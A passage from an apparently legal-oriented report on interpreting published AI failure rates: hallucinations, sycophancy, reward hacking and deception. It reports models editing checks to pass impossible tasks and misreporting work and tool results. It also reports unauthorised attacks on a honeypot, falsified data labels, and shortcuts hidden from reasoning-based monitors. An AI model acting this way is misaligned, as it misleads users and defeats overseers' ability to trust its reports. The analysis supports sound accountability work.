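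Outsiders may also struggle to assess such tests. Fortune (2026) quotes Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complaining that the GPT-6 Astra card gives hardly any information about its internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside the company can calculate a confidence interval. A plaintiff might be able to get the number through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence.

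### Questions about law and medicine

Hallucination rates for general conversation may not apply to professional questions, and the figures developers publish for professional subjects can be just as hard to use. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, which collects companies' claims and the evidence for them, records an OpenAI statement, based on internal tests, that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance.

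The reported figure is a relative reduction, given without a starting rate. It could describe a fall from 20% to 9.5%, which would leave almost one claim in ten wrong, or a fall from 0.2% to 0.095%, which would leave fewer than one in a thousand wrong. The figure also combines three fields, so readers cannot tell whether legal answers improved as much as medical ones. On conversations that users had flagged for errors, the same upgrade reduced inaccurate claims by 37.3%, so the size of the improvement depended on the prompts.

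The statement is still useful evidence of what OpenAI knew. It shows that the company had tested for hallucinations in fields where a false answer can cause serious harm, and that it was able to reduce them. A plaintiff injured by the older model could ask when OpenAI learned of that model's error rate and whether it could have reduced the rate sooner.

Health scores also don't measure error rates. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a test of how models handle clinicians' questions. Graders give points for meeting a list of criteria, so a reply can lose points for leaving out useful advice even if everything in it is true. The score therefore doesn't mean that 35% of Astra's answers were false. OpenAI adjusts the score for length, because longer replies have more chances to meet the criteria. In September 2026 the company revised Astra's health scores after finding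 that it had configured the tests wrongly, so an expert should check which version of the card a quoted score comes from.

To estimate the risk in professional use, researchers would need to test the product that professionals use on realistic questions from their field, and have qualified people check the answers against primary sources. They would also need a comparison group working without AI, because lawyers and doctors make mistakes too. If the AI system replaced a method that was wrong just as often, it may not have increased the risk.

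### Court filings with invented citations

The best-known hallucinations in professional work are invented court cases. The ABA Journal profiles Damien Charlotin in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). His database collects legal decisions in cases where generative AI produced fake citations or other invented material. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a similar list, which reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October 2026, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

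These lists are strong evidence that the failure happens and that people in the industry should know about it. They also show that users rely on false answers without checking them, even when checking is part of their job. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes a High Court dispute between two Nigerian oil companies in which a barrister relied on a ruling that AI had invented. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior Crown prosecutor also cited a nonexistent case, apparently after an AI answer appeared during an internet search. A developer would struggle to argue that this kind of reliance was unforeseeable.

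But the lists cannot show how often AI systems invent citations, because they provide a numerator without a denominator. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. Several things also have to happen before a case appears on a list:

recorded cases = N × p × (1 − c) × d

N is the number of filings prepared with AI, p is the share of drafts in which the AI invents a citation, c is the share of those drafts that someone corrects before filing, and d is the share of the uncorrected filings that lead to a public decision and reach the list. The list gives only the number on the left.

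For example, 100 recorded cases could come from 20,000 filings if p is 10%, c is 90% and d is 50%, or from a million filings if p is 1%, c is 95% and d is 20%. The failure rate is ten times as high in the first example, but the list would look the same. A rising count could likewise reflect more use of AI or more vigilant judges, even if the models had improved.

The numerator is uncertain too. Bot Mutiny reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a police officer used Microsoft's Copilot to write an emotional victim statement, which is a misuse of AI but not an invented citation. Lee's total covers the whole United Kingdom and includes suspected cases, so the two counts are not comparable.

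Some entries in lists of AI incidents may not involve AI. In *State v. Smith*, decided in December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief, and the court did not determine where the citations came from. *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that an incident tracker run by Axis Intelligence listed the case among 48 documented AI incidents. The lawyer's denial does not prove that AI was absent, but if a plaintiff offers such a list in evidence, the defendant will probably challenge it case by case.

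A random sample of filings would be better evidence of frequency. Researchers could check every citation in the sample and report the share of filings that contain an invented one. To turn that into a failure rate for AI, they would also need to know which filers had used AI and how many invented citations those filers had removed before filing.

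## Sycophancy rates in tests and in use

Sycophancy is harder to check for than invented citations, which anyone can detect by looking up the case. A grader has to judge how much agreement or praise was warranted in the user's situation. Careful graders often disagree about the same reply, so a published rate means little without the grading rule used to produce it.

### Telling tact from sycophancy

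The user who wants to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant might add that they are afraid of letting the friend down. A good reply could acknowledge the fear and still advise against the investment. Some graders would pass that reply, while others would mark it down for its sympathy.

Some tests avoid the problem by using questions with known answers. In the benchmark SycEval, a model answers a question in mathematics or medicine, a simulated user disputes the answer, and any switch between right and wrong counts as sycophancy. But *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) argues that challenges such as "Are you sure?" do not distinguish sycophancy from a general lack of robustness. A model may change its answer simply because it was unsure.

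Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, repeated SycEval's procedure on 400 questions and had two models grade the same answers. GPT-4o flagged 93 as sycophantic and Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 40. The researchers then read the 20 Gemini flags that their own grader had rejected. In nine, the tested model had properly corrected a mistake, and in eleven it had kept a correct answer that Gemini misjudged. That leaves 20 cases in which the tested model gave up a correct answer. The sycophancy rate for the same set of answers was therefore 23%, 10% or 5%, depending on the grading.

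Personal advice can't be scored against an answer key, so *ELEPHANT* (2025) introduced a benchmark that flags emotional validation, indirect language and acceptance of the user's framing. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this benchmark by having a model write 50 pairs of equally warm replies. In each pair, one reply reached the conclusion that the facts supported and the other just endorsed the user. ELEPHANT's validation grader flagged all 50 of the sound replies and 48 of the flattering ones, so a high validation rate may reflect only warmth.

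A model can also score well on a sycophancy test by being harsh. ELEPHANT includes disputes from a Reddit forum whose readers vote on whether the person posting was in the wrong. Google's Gemini excused only 18% of the people readers had found at fault, the lowest share of any model tested, but it condemned 47% of those readers had cleared. Klem and Peters (2026) note in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* that SycEval ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of a group of models, while ELEPHANT ranked the same group in the opposite order.

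People also disagree about sycophancy. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), five people rated replies from Gemini models. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), averaged 0.58 on whether a reply was sycophantic and only 0.21 on how sycophantic it was. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a test of AI tutors, automated graders disagreed most about replies that combined empathy, hedging, partial concession and correction. Many replies that end up in litigation will probably be of this mixed kind.

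An expert should therefore write the grading rule before looking at the results and have several people apply it. In the restaurant case, the rule might count a reply as sycophantic if it endorses the investment without good grounds, whatever its tone.

### Controlled tests

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from the same Reddit forum in which readers had found the poster at fault. On average, the models told 51% of these posters that they were not at fault. The rate covers only disputes of this kind, so it does not show how often a model wrongly sides with users in general.

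The researchers also used 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone. The models endorsed the action 47% of the time, but only replies that explicitly took a side count towards that figure. The median model took a side in 1,432 replies. If the models answered every statement, they explicitly endorsed the action in only about a tenth of all their replies:

0.47 × 1,432 / 6,560 ≈ 0.10

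Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people read a reply to an imaginary conflict, and in the other they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Some got a sycophantic version, while others got one that did not simply take their side. The sycophantic version left people more convinced that they were right and reduced their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% for the imaginary conflicts and 10% for the real ones. This is useful evidence on causation, although the researchers measured people's intentions and not their later behaviour.

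Sycophancy often develops as a conversation goes on. Pulipaka and colleagues had a simulated user send each of eight models five messages, adapting the pressure to the model's replies. Across 390 such scenarios, the share in which the model was sycophantic ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. About a third of the failures were severe. Some 94% came after the first reply, so a one-message test would have missed them.

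These rates come from a test designed to elicit sycophancy. The researchers built two versions of each scenario, and if a DeepSeek model failed on only one, they kept that version.

The researchers also tested a standing instruction to put accuracy first, which cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini's from 64.4% to 7.4%. But it made Gemini much colder. In a separate set of 110 scenarios, Gemini ignored, distorted or overrode what the user had shared 41.8% of the time, up from 5.5%. A more balanced instruction reduced sycophancy to 8.2% for Astra and 24.9% for Gemini without making either model colder. A plaintiff could cite the balanced instruction as a precaution that costs almost nothing, but the researchers tuned it to their own grading rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

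Test results also depend on how researchers access the model. Klem and Peters cite a review in which 96% of 113 sycophancy studies had tested models mainly through the API, while most of the public uses an app or website. They sent the same prompts both ways to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek and collected 57,000 responses. The consumer versions were generally more sycophantic, with odds ratios as high as 7.56. An odds ratio multiplies the odds, not the rate, so a ratio of 7.56 would raise a rate of 20% to 65% and a rate of 60% to 92%.

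DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern on one measure, how often a model told both sides of a dispute that they were not at fault. DeepSeek did so in 43% of disputes through the website and 82.3% through the API. An expert therefore cannot use a standard correction to convert an API result into a rate for the consumer product.

### A test score and live traffic that fell together

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was too sycophantic, and explained its response publicly that May. After that, it would be hard for the company to deny knowing about the problem. It trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic and measured the result in two ways.

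OpenAI tested GPT-4o and gpt-5-main for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad reply. On this test, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and gpt-5-main scored 0.052, which is 64% lower. The company also graded a random sample of replies from an early trial on live traffic. Sycophancy was 69% less prevalent with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less prevalent for paid users.

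The test predicted the direction and approximate size of the change, which is good evidence that the improvement was real. The evidence is weaker if OpenAI used the same grader throughout, because the company rewarded the model during training for low sycophancy scores, and a model can learn to satisfy a particular grader.

For live traffic, OpenAI published only the relative fall in sycophancy, not the rate for either model, so neither result shows how often users received sycophantic replies. OpenAI also does not explain in the card whether 0.145 is a share of replies or an average degree of sycophancy, so the figure cannot reliably be quoted as 14.5% of replies.

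A new model can also do worse than its predecessor in tests but better in live traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) covers emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot or attachment to it. On difficult test conversations, GPT-5.1 Thinking gave an acceptable reply 78.5% of the time, compared with 81.2% for its predecessor. In early measurements on live traffic, it did better than its predecessor, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that result. The company explains that the test conversations are close to a worst case because they are typically very long and already contain bad replies from earlier models.

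### Conversations seeking personal guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports how often ordinary sycophancy occurs in actual use. The company sampled 1 million conversations on claude.ai from March and April 2026, and filtering for unique users left about 639,000. In about 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave proportionate praise and spoke frankly.

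Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Typical failures included agreeing that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, and helping someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

The flagged conversations make up about 0.5% of all 639,000, but this is not Claude's overall rate of sycophancy, because Anthropic did not grade the other 94% for this study. Some of those users may have wanted an opinion on an essay or a business plan. Filtering for unique users prevents a few heavy users from dominating the result, but it also gives them less weight than they have in actual traffic. This matters if the injured person talked to Claude every day.

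Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of those in which the user did not. This is consistent with the finding from *FIGS* that most failures come after the first reply. But users pushed back in at least 15% of conversations, so the overall rate should be a little over 10%, not the published 9%. Rounding does not explain the difference. Anthropic may have calculated the rates on different sets of conversations, and an expert who relies on them should ask whether it did.

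The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is a larger source of uncertainty. If it had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, an observed rate of 9% would mean a true rate of about 5%. The automated judge in *The Granularity Gap* had no false positives but missed three of nine sycophantic replies. If Sonnet 4.5 had those error rates, the true rate for Claude would be 13.5%. Anthropic's staff checked only a small subset of the grading by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share.

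### Replaying conversations that had gone wrong

Anthropic used the patterns it found to write training scenarios about relationships for two later models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It then tested both on real guidance conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations through the feedback button. Each new model received the first part of a conversation, with the earlier model's replies presented as its own. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and both new models also improved on other subjects.

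Every conversation in the replay had already gone wrong, whereas three-quarters of ordinary relationship conversations had not, so this result does not mean that the rate in ordinary ones fell from 25% to 12.5%. The new model also had to continue from bad replies that it might never have given. Models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have written, so the test probably overstates how often the new model fails in use. Selecting only conversations that had gone wrong may also exaggerate the improvement, as with the conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged for errors.

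The replay is better evidence about precautions, because Anthropic found a failure in its traffic, trained against it and saw an improvement. The company says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

### Severe cases

Excessive praise for a short story rarely hurts anyone. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could do more damage. They analysed about 1.5 million claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic published these rates:

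| Potential for | Severe | Moderate | Mild | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 60 | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 70 | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 50 | The user leaves many decisions and actions to Claude |

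Only the rate for distorted beliefs mainly measures something Claude did wrong. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which Claude agreed with users who believed they were under surveillance or were prophets. The definitions for value judgements and actions depend largely on how far the user relied on Claude, so a defendant can fairly object to calling the rates for those two categories failure rates.

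All these figures measure potential for harm, not injuries. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had begun, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found such signs for distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for distorted actions in 0.018%. They think these rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to mention it. Nobody contacted the users to confirm that they had been injured.

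With more than 1,000 conversations graded severe for distorted beliefs, sampling error is small. Grading error could be much larger. The grader came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but a severe conversation graded moderate still counts as within one level. If a tenth of the conversations graded moderate for distorted beliefs were really severe, the severe rate would be about one and a half times as high. The screening step also missed slightly more than 10% of moderate and severe cases.

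Counting complaints would identify far fewer cases. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users gave below-average approval when there were signs that they had acted against their own values or judgement, but those who had apparently acted on false beliefs remained satisfied. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues likewise rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. A developer therefore cannot treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its model rarely misleads people in this way.

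In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even though Anthropic reports that its newer models are less sycophantic. The company does not know why. People may have begun to discuss more personal matters with Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Emotional reliance on ChatGPT

Two of the 20 categories in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT traffic cover conduct that is related to sycophancy but more serious. None covers ordinary sycophancy. The study, by Williams and colleagues, found that GPT-5.4 encouraged harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation in its relationship with the user in 32.1 of every 100,000 replies (about one in 3,100), up from 12.6 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 reinforced or escalated delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 replies (about one in 19,000).

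Anthropic's rate for severe distortion of beliefs, about 76 per 100,000, is nearly 15 times OpenAI's rate for delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. The two rates measure different things, so this does not show that Claude is 15 times as dangerous. Anthropic's category is broader because it includes fabricated information. Anthropic also graded whole conversations, some with dozens of replies, while OpenAI graded only the last reply in each. If a chatbot endorses a user's delusion halfway through a conversation and ends with a harmless reply, the conversation counts in Anthropic's figure but not in OpenAI's.

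## Reward hacking and deceptive behaviour in tests and in use

Reward hacking and deceptive behaviour are usually easier to verify than sycophancy, because graders can often compare a log of what the model did with what it reported. In some published tests, models cheat in more than half of the runs, while related failures appear in well under 1% of ordinary ChatGPT replies. Much of this gap comes from how researchers build the tests.

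### Tasks that cannot be completed honestly

Suppose a researcher asks a model to write a program that sorts invoices by date, then changes one of the automatic checks so that it contradicts the instructions. A program that follows the instructions will fail that check, even if the model points out the contradiction. The model can pass only by editing the check or by writing code that produces the expected output for that check alone. Both are cheating, so the researcher can grade the model simply by seeing whether it passes.

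Anthropic includes impossible tasks in its safety tests. *Reward Hacking*, a web summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the share of tasks on which two models cheated, with and without an added instruction against it:

| Impossible tasks | Model | No instruction | Instruction against hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
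| Operating a computer through its screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The instruction cut the newer model's cheating rate by almost half on the coding problems and by more than two-thirds on the screen tasks. It helped less with Opus 4.6, which cheated more often on the screen tasks with the instruction than without it. That increase may be due to chance, but a plaintiff who proposes such an instruction as a low-burden precaution should have evidence that it works on the model in the case.

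These percentages measure how willing a model is to cheat under pressure. They don't show how often it cheats in use, because most real tasks have an honest solution. The rate in use depends on both kinds of task:

rate in use = q × h₁ + (1 − q) × h₀

Here q is the share of real tasks that are impossible, h₁ is the hacking rate on those tasks and h₀ is the rate on the others. If one task in 200 is impossible and the model hacks 37.5% of them, impossible tasks contribute only about 0.19 percentage points to the rate in use. The test estimates only h₁. A developer could estimate q and h₀ from its own traffic, but outsiders usually can't.

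Sometimes h₁, the rate of cheating on impossible tasks, is still the right number. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI agent to reconcile a set of accounts but forgets to upload one of the bank statements, and the agent makes the totals match by inventing an entry. People often forget files, and for someone who has done so, h₁ is a better guide to the risk than the rate across all tasks, which the developer may put at less than one in 500.

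### Results for the newest models

OpenAI built a related test for GPT-6 Astra from the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Difficult ExploitGym problems had been central to an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI added a honeypot to the test, a second flag planted as a temptation in a neighbouring system that the model had no permission to attack.

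OpenAI reports in the Astra card that GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort and without the safeguards used in production. Astra never attacked the honeypot, but it captured the proper flag in only 1.3% of runs and failed in the rest. In its launch announcement, OpenAI gives Sol's rate as 48%, apparently for the same test. Different reasoning effort may explain the gap, so an expert who quotes either figure should give the setting.

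If testers see no failures in n independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level, so 300 clean runs are compatible with a rate of 1%. This bound applies only to the scenario that the testers tried. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that the zero result doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings.

The same card also reports a much worse result from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Everything was simulated, including the outside companies and software projects that Astra could reach. Astra took malicious actions against those outsiders in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled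 it out more explicitly. A defendant could therefore truthfully quote a rate of 0% from the card, while a plaintiff could quote 12%.

Anthropic's newest model also cheats less often in tests that tempt it to cheat. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on an unfinished honeypot benchmark, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The 10% is an average across environments. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of them, and two accounted for most of the failures. In one honeypot it cheated in 34% of runs, though in far fewer when the prompt disclosed that it was a test.

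Some of that cheating was hard to spot. When peralice first skimmed the runs that the automated grader had flagged, they looked like false alarms because Fable 5.2 described its solutions as legitimate. A closer look showed that the numbers it reported differed materially from those in its code. A reviewer who read only the model's account would have wrongly overruled the grader. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary coding task. peralice's impression is that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that the large improvement is limited to temptations that are easy to recognise.

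Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. These improvements help users but make it harder for a developer to argue that cheating by its older models was unavoidable.

### Calculator hacking

The clearest case of reward hacking in a released product is calculator hacking, the false searches described earlier, which first appeared with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. For example, if someone asks what a 17.5% service charge adds to a bill, the model might enter the sum into the browser tool and present the step as research. The answer may well be correct, but the model gives the false impression that it consulted a source.

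A plausible explanation is that training rewarded the model for using the browser, whether or not it looked anything up. Most users would not be harmed if the model got a sum right but misreported how it did so. The danger is greater if a user doesn't check the answer because they believe the model searched for it.

Williams and colleagues found calculator hacking in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 from GPT-5.4, about three times as many. OpenAI already knew about the problem and, on 6 March 2026, before releasing GPT-5.4, registered it as one of the categories it would measure. It also forecast the rate, but the forecast was far too low. In a negligence claim about GPT-5.4, a plaintiff could therefore show that OpenAI had actual knowledge of the failure, while OpenAI could show that it had expected the failure to be very rare.

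For GPT-5.1, the argument would depend on constructive knowledge, meaning whether the developer should have known of the problem. Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations with that model and concluded that an automated audit of the replies would have revealed calculator hacking before release. This is evidence that a developer could have discovered the problem in time, but weaker evidence that a reasonable developer would have done so in November 2025, because the researchers ran the audit afterwards.

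Another of their categories, "confirmation hacking", is when a model asks for needless clarification instead of finishing the task. Its rate fell from 45.0 to 17.6 per 100,000 between the same two models. One kind of failure can become rarer while another becomes more common, so a general claim that a new model is "more honest" or "less honest" is weak evidence about the failure in a particular case.

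### Scenario tests of deception

Researchers often test for deception by giving a model a goal that conflicts with honesty. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes one such scenario from 2025. The model takes measurements for an organisation and reports them to an auditor, and an honest report could lead regulators to shut the organisation down. GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs, and in 21% when its instructions added that nothing except its assigned goal mattered.

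Across 24 environments, Apollo found that GPT-5 acted deceptively in 2.46% of runs on average and the older model o3 in 5.12%. A research version of GPT-5 without the usual safety training averaged 28.36%. Rates varied widely between scenarios. In the auditing scenario, for example, o3 made false reports in at most 1% of runs.

This average depends on which 24 situations the researchers invented, and it weights them without regard to how often each occurs in real use. It is therefore not the probability of anything that happens to a user. If Apollo had added ten harmless scenarios, the average would have fallen without any change in the model.

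It also depends on the grading rule. After OpenAI published its system card, Apollo Research adopted a stricter definition of deception for one environment, an impossible coding task, and GPT-5's rate there fell from 57% to 2.1%. In a simple average over 24 environments, that change lowers the result by

(57 − 2.1) / 24 ≈ 2.3 percentage points

The revised average was 2.46%, and it would have been nearly twice as high under the old definition. A lawyer who compares two models' averages needs to check that both were calculated by the same rules.

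Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra in six environments a year later, but the result in OpenAI's card that is suitable for comparison comes from a single task. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100 (36%). The Wilson intervals are about 0.11% to 0.27% for Astra and 27% to 46% for Sol, so chance cannot explain the difference. Astra falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do.

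The 0.17% can't be compared with GPT-5's 2.46% to show a 93% fall in deception, because one is a rate on a single task and the other is an average over 24. Apollo doesn't think the low rates it found are substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. It had only three days for testing, and the model often showed signs of knowing it was being tested.

### False reports in ChatGPT traffic

The deception that researchers have found in ordinary use looks different. It consists mostly of false reports about the model's own work. Williams and colleagues measured several kinds:

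| What the model does | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.4, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to have finished the task or answered the question when it hasn't | 256.0 | 259.1 | 1 in 390 |
| Misstates what a tool returned, or invents a result | 65.0 | 206.8 | 1 in 480 |
| Claims first-hand experiences, possessions or contacts in the physical world | 49.0 | 34.5 | 1 in 2,900 |
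| Claims to be working in the background when it isn't | 16.0 | 8.3 | 1 in 12,000 |

A user who asks a model for every date in a long contract may get half of them, with an assurance that the list is complete. Another may get a message to come back in an hour for a report that the model is not writing. These failures can cause losses if people rely on the responses, even though they have little to do with a hidden plan.

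These categories can overlap, so the share of GPT-5.4 replies with a false report about completed work, tools or background activity must be between 259 and 474 per 100,000, or about one in 390 to one in 210.

False reports about tools were more than three times as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2. Calculator hacking probably accounts for little of the rise. Even if the grader had also flagged every case of it as a false report about a tool, those cases would account for only 24 of the additional 142 per 100,000. GPT-5.4 may have used tools more often, which would have given it more chances to misreport them.

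The denominator matters for the same reason. It includes poems, jokes and other replies that involved no tools. If only a quarter of replies involved tools and all the false reports came from those, the rate among them would be about one in 120. A plaintiff who had asked ChatGPT to search for something should argue for counting only replies that involved tools, and the developer's logs would show how many there were.

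Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed representative ChatGPT conversations with the model and found some kinds of deception more common than with GPT-5.4 and others less common. The company warns that these estimates are probably biased, because its replays with GPT-5.4 did not match the rates measured when that model was in use.

### Tests of false reporting

OpenAI also tests for false reports directly, by giving a model work that it cannot complete. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI describes coding tasks with an obstacle that nobody could remove, such as missing network access, as well as browsing tasks with broken tools and questions about images that were not there. It counted how often the model's answer was deceptive:

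| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Question about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

These tests resemble the failures in ChatGPT traffic more closely than Apollo's scenarios do, because they involve ordinary requests and nobody gives the model a reason to lie. Their failure rates are still far higher than those in traffic, because every test task has something wrong with it, and a model has much less to cover up when its tools work.

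OpenAI attributes part of the problem to training, in which a model can earn a high reward by tricking an imperfect grader. To address this, it put gpt-5-thinking in impossible situations during training and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do the task. A plaintiff can use the improvement over o3 to argue that this training was a precaution the developer knew how to take by August 2025. The defendant can reply that the model still gave deceptive answers to about one in six of the coding tasks after this training.

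OpenAI reports that, at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims about its coding work four times as often as Astra and was ten times as likely not to admit that its search tool was unavailable. The company chose the coding tasks to bring out dishonesty and warns that the rates will not match those in production. It also ran these tests without the instructions against deception that its own products include, so a business that builds on the API without similar instructions may see higher rates than ChatGPT users do.

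### Coding agents

The ChatGPT figures leave out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which does long, multi-step tasks and has more opportunities to cut corners. To study Codex, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given it, using another model to simulate the responses of outside tools. A monitor graded each result for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Severity | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
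|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| 3 or above | 0.135% (73 tasks) | 0.063% (34 tasks) |

Low-severity flags were common, at about one task in seven for Astra. Typical examples are a model overstating its confidence or its success, though the category also includes conduct that is not deceptive. Severity 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

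Severity 4 requires evidence that the misbehaviour is part of a broader plan. OpenAI has never had a genuine case at this level, and the monitor has assigned it only by mistake or in artificial tests. This is the best available evidence that the deception found in use so far consists mainly of false reports that make work look finished. The dramatic scenarios test whether a model would deceive strategically if it had a strong reason to, which is worth knowing even if few users ever create such a situation.

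OpenAI reports that an earlier replay gave a severity-3 rate of 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The newer rates of 0.063% and 0.135% don't show that Codex became more dangerous, because OpenAI had since changed the tasks and increased the number of categories it tracks from six to eleven. In the earlier study, the monitor detected 97.6% of clearly severe examples but only 69% of borderline ones.

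These are OpenAI employees working on OpenAI's software. The company treats the results mainly as evidence about risks inside its own business. A small firm that lets Codex manage its customer records might write vaguer instructions and notice fewer mistakes, so the rate there could be higher.

### Relying on the model's written reasoning

As with fabricated facts, a grader that relies on a model's written reasoning can miss deception that the model doesn't write down.

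Suppose a developer's training unintentionally penalises a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning. Before the training, the model takes 100 shortcuts in a set of tasks and mentions 90 of them. Afterwards, it takes 60 and mentions 36. A grader that relies on the reasoning would count a fall from 90 to 36, or 60%, but the total number of shortcuts has fallen by only 40%, and the number of concealed shortcuts has risen from 10 to 24.

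A defendant who relies on a falling deception rate should therefore have to show that the model's reasoning remained as informative as before. OpenAI would have some difficulty showing this for Astra, because it reports that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The company is fairly confident, however, that it did not directly penalise reasoning to any significant extent. The monitor of the Codex tasks relied on reasoning, so part of the fall in low-severity flags could reflect less revealing reasoning instead of better conduct. The fall in severe flags is more trustworthy, because an action such as deleting data usually shows up in the record of what the agent did.

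Williams and colleagues estimated rates of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT traffic by having models continue conversations from WildChat, a public collection of older chats. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the models' reasoning and 3.1 when it could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. An outside expert without access to the reasoning can therefore still produce a rough estimate.

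How much evidence is lost without the model's reasoning depends on the kind of failure. Nobody can identify a fabricated fact, as OpenAI defines it, without the reasoning, but a false claim about a search can be checked against the log, whatever the model wrote in its reasoning. A plaintiff who expects a dispute about the model's intentions may therefore do better to base the complaint on a false report that the log can disprove.

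A plaintiff might argue that, as a precaution, the developer should have trained the model not to plan deception in its reasoning. The developer could answer that such training may hide the deception without stopping it, and would make the product harder to monitor.

### A test that affected outsiders

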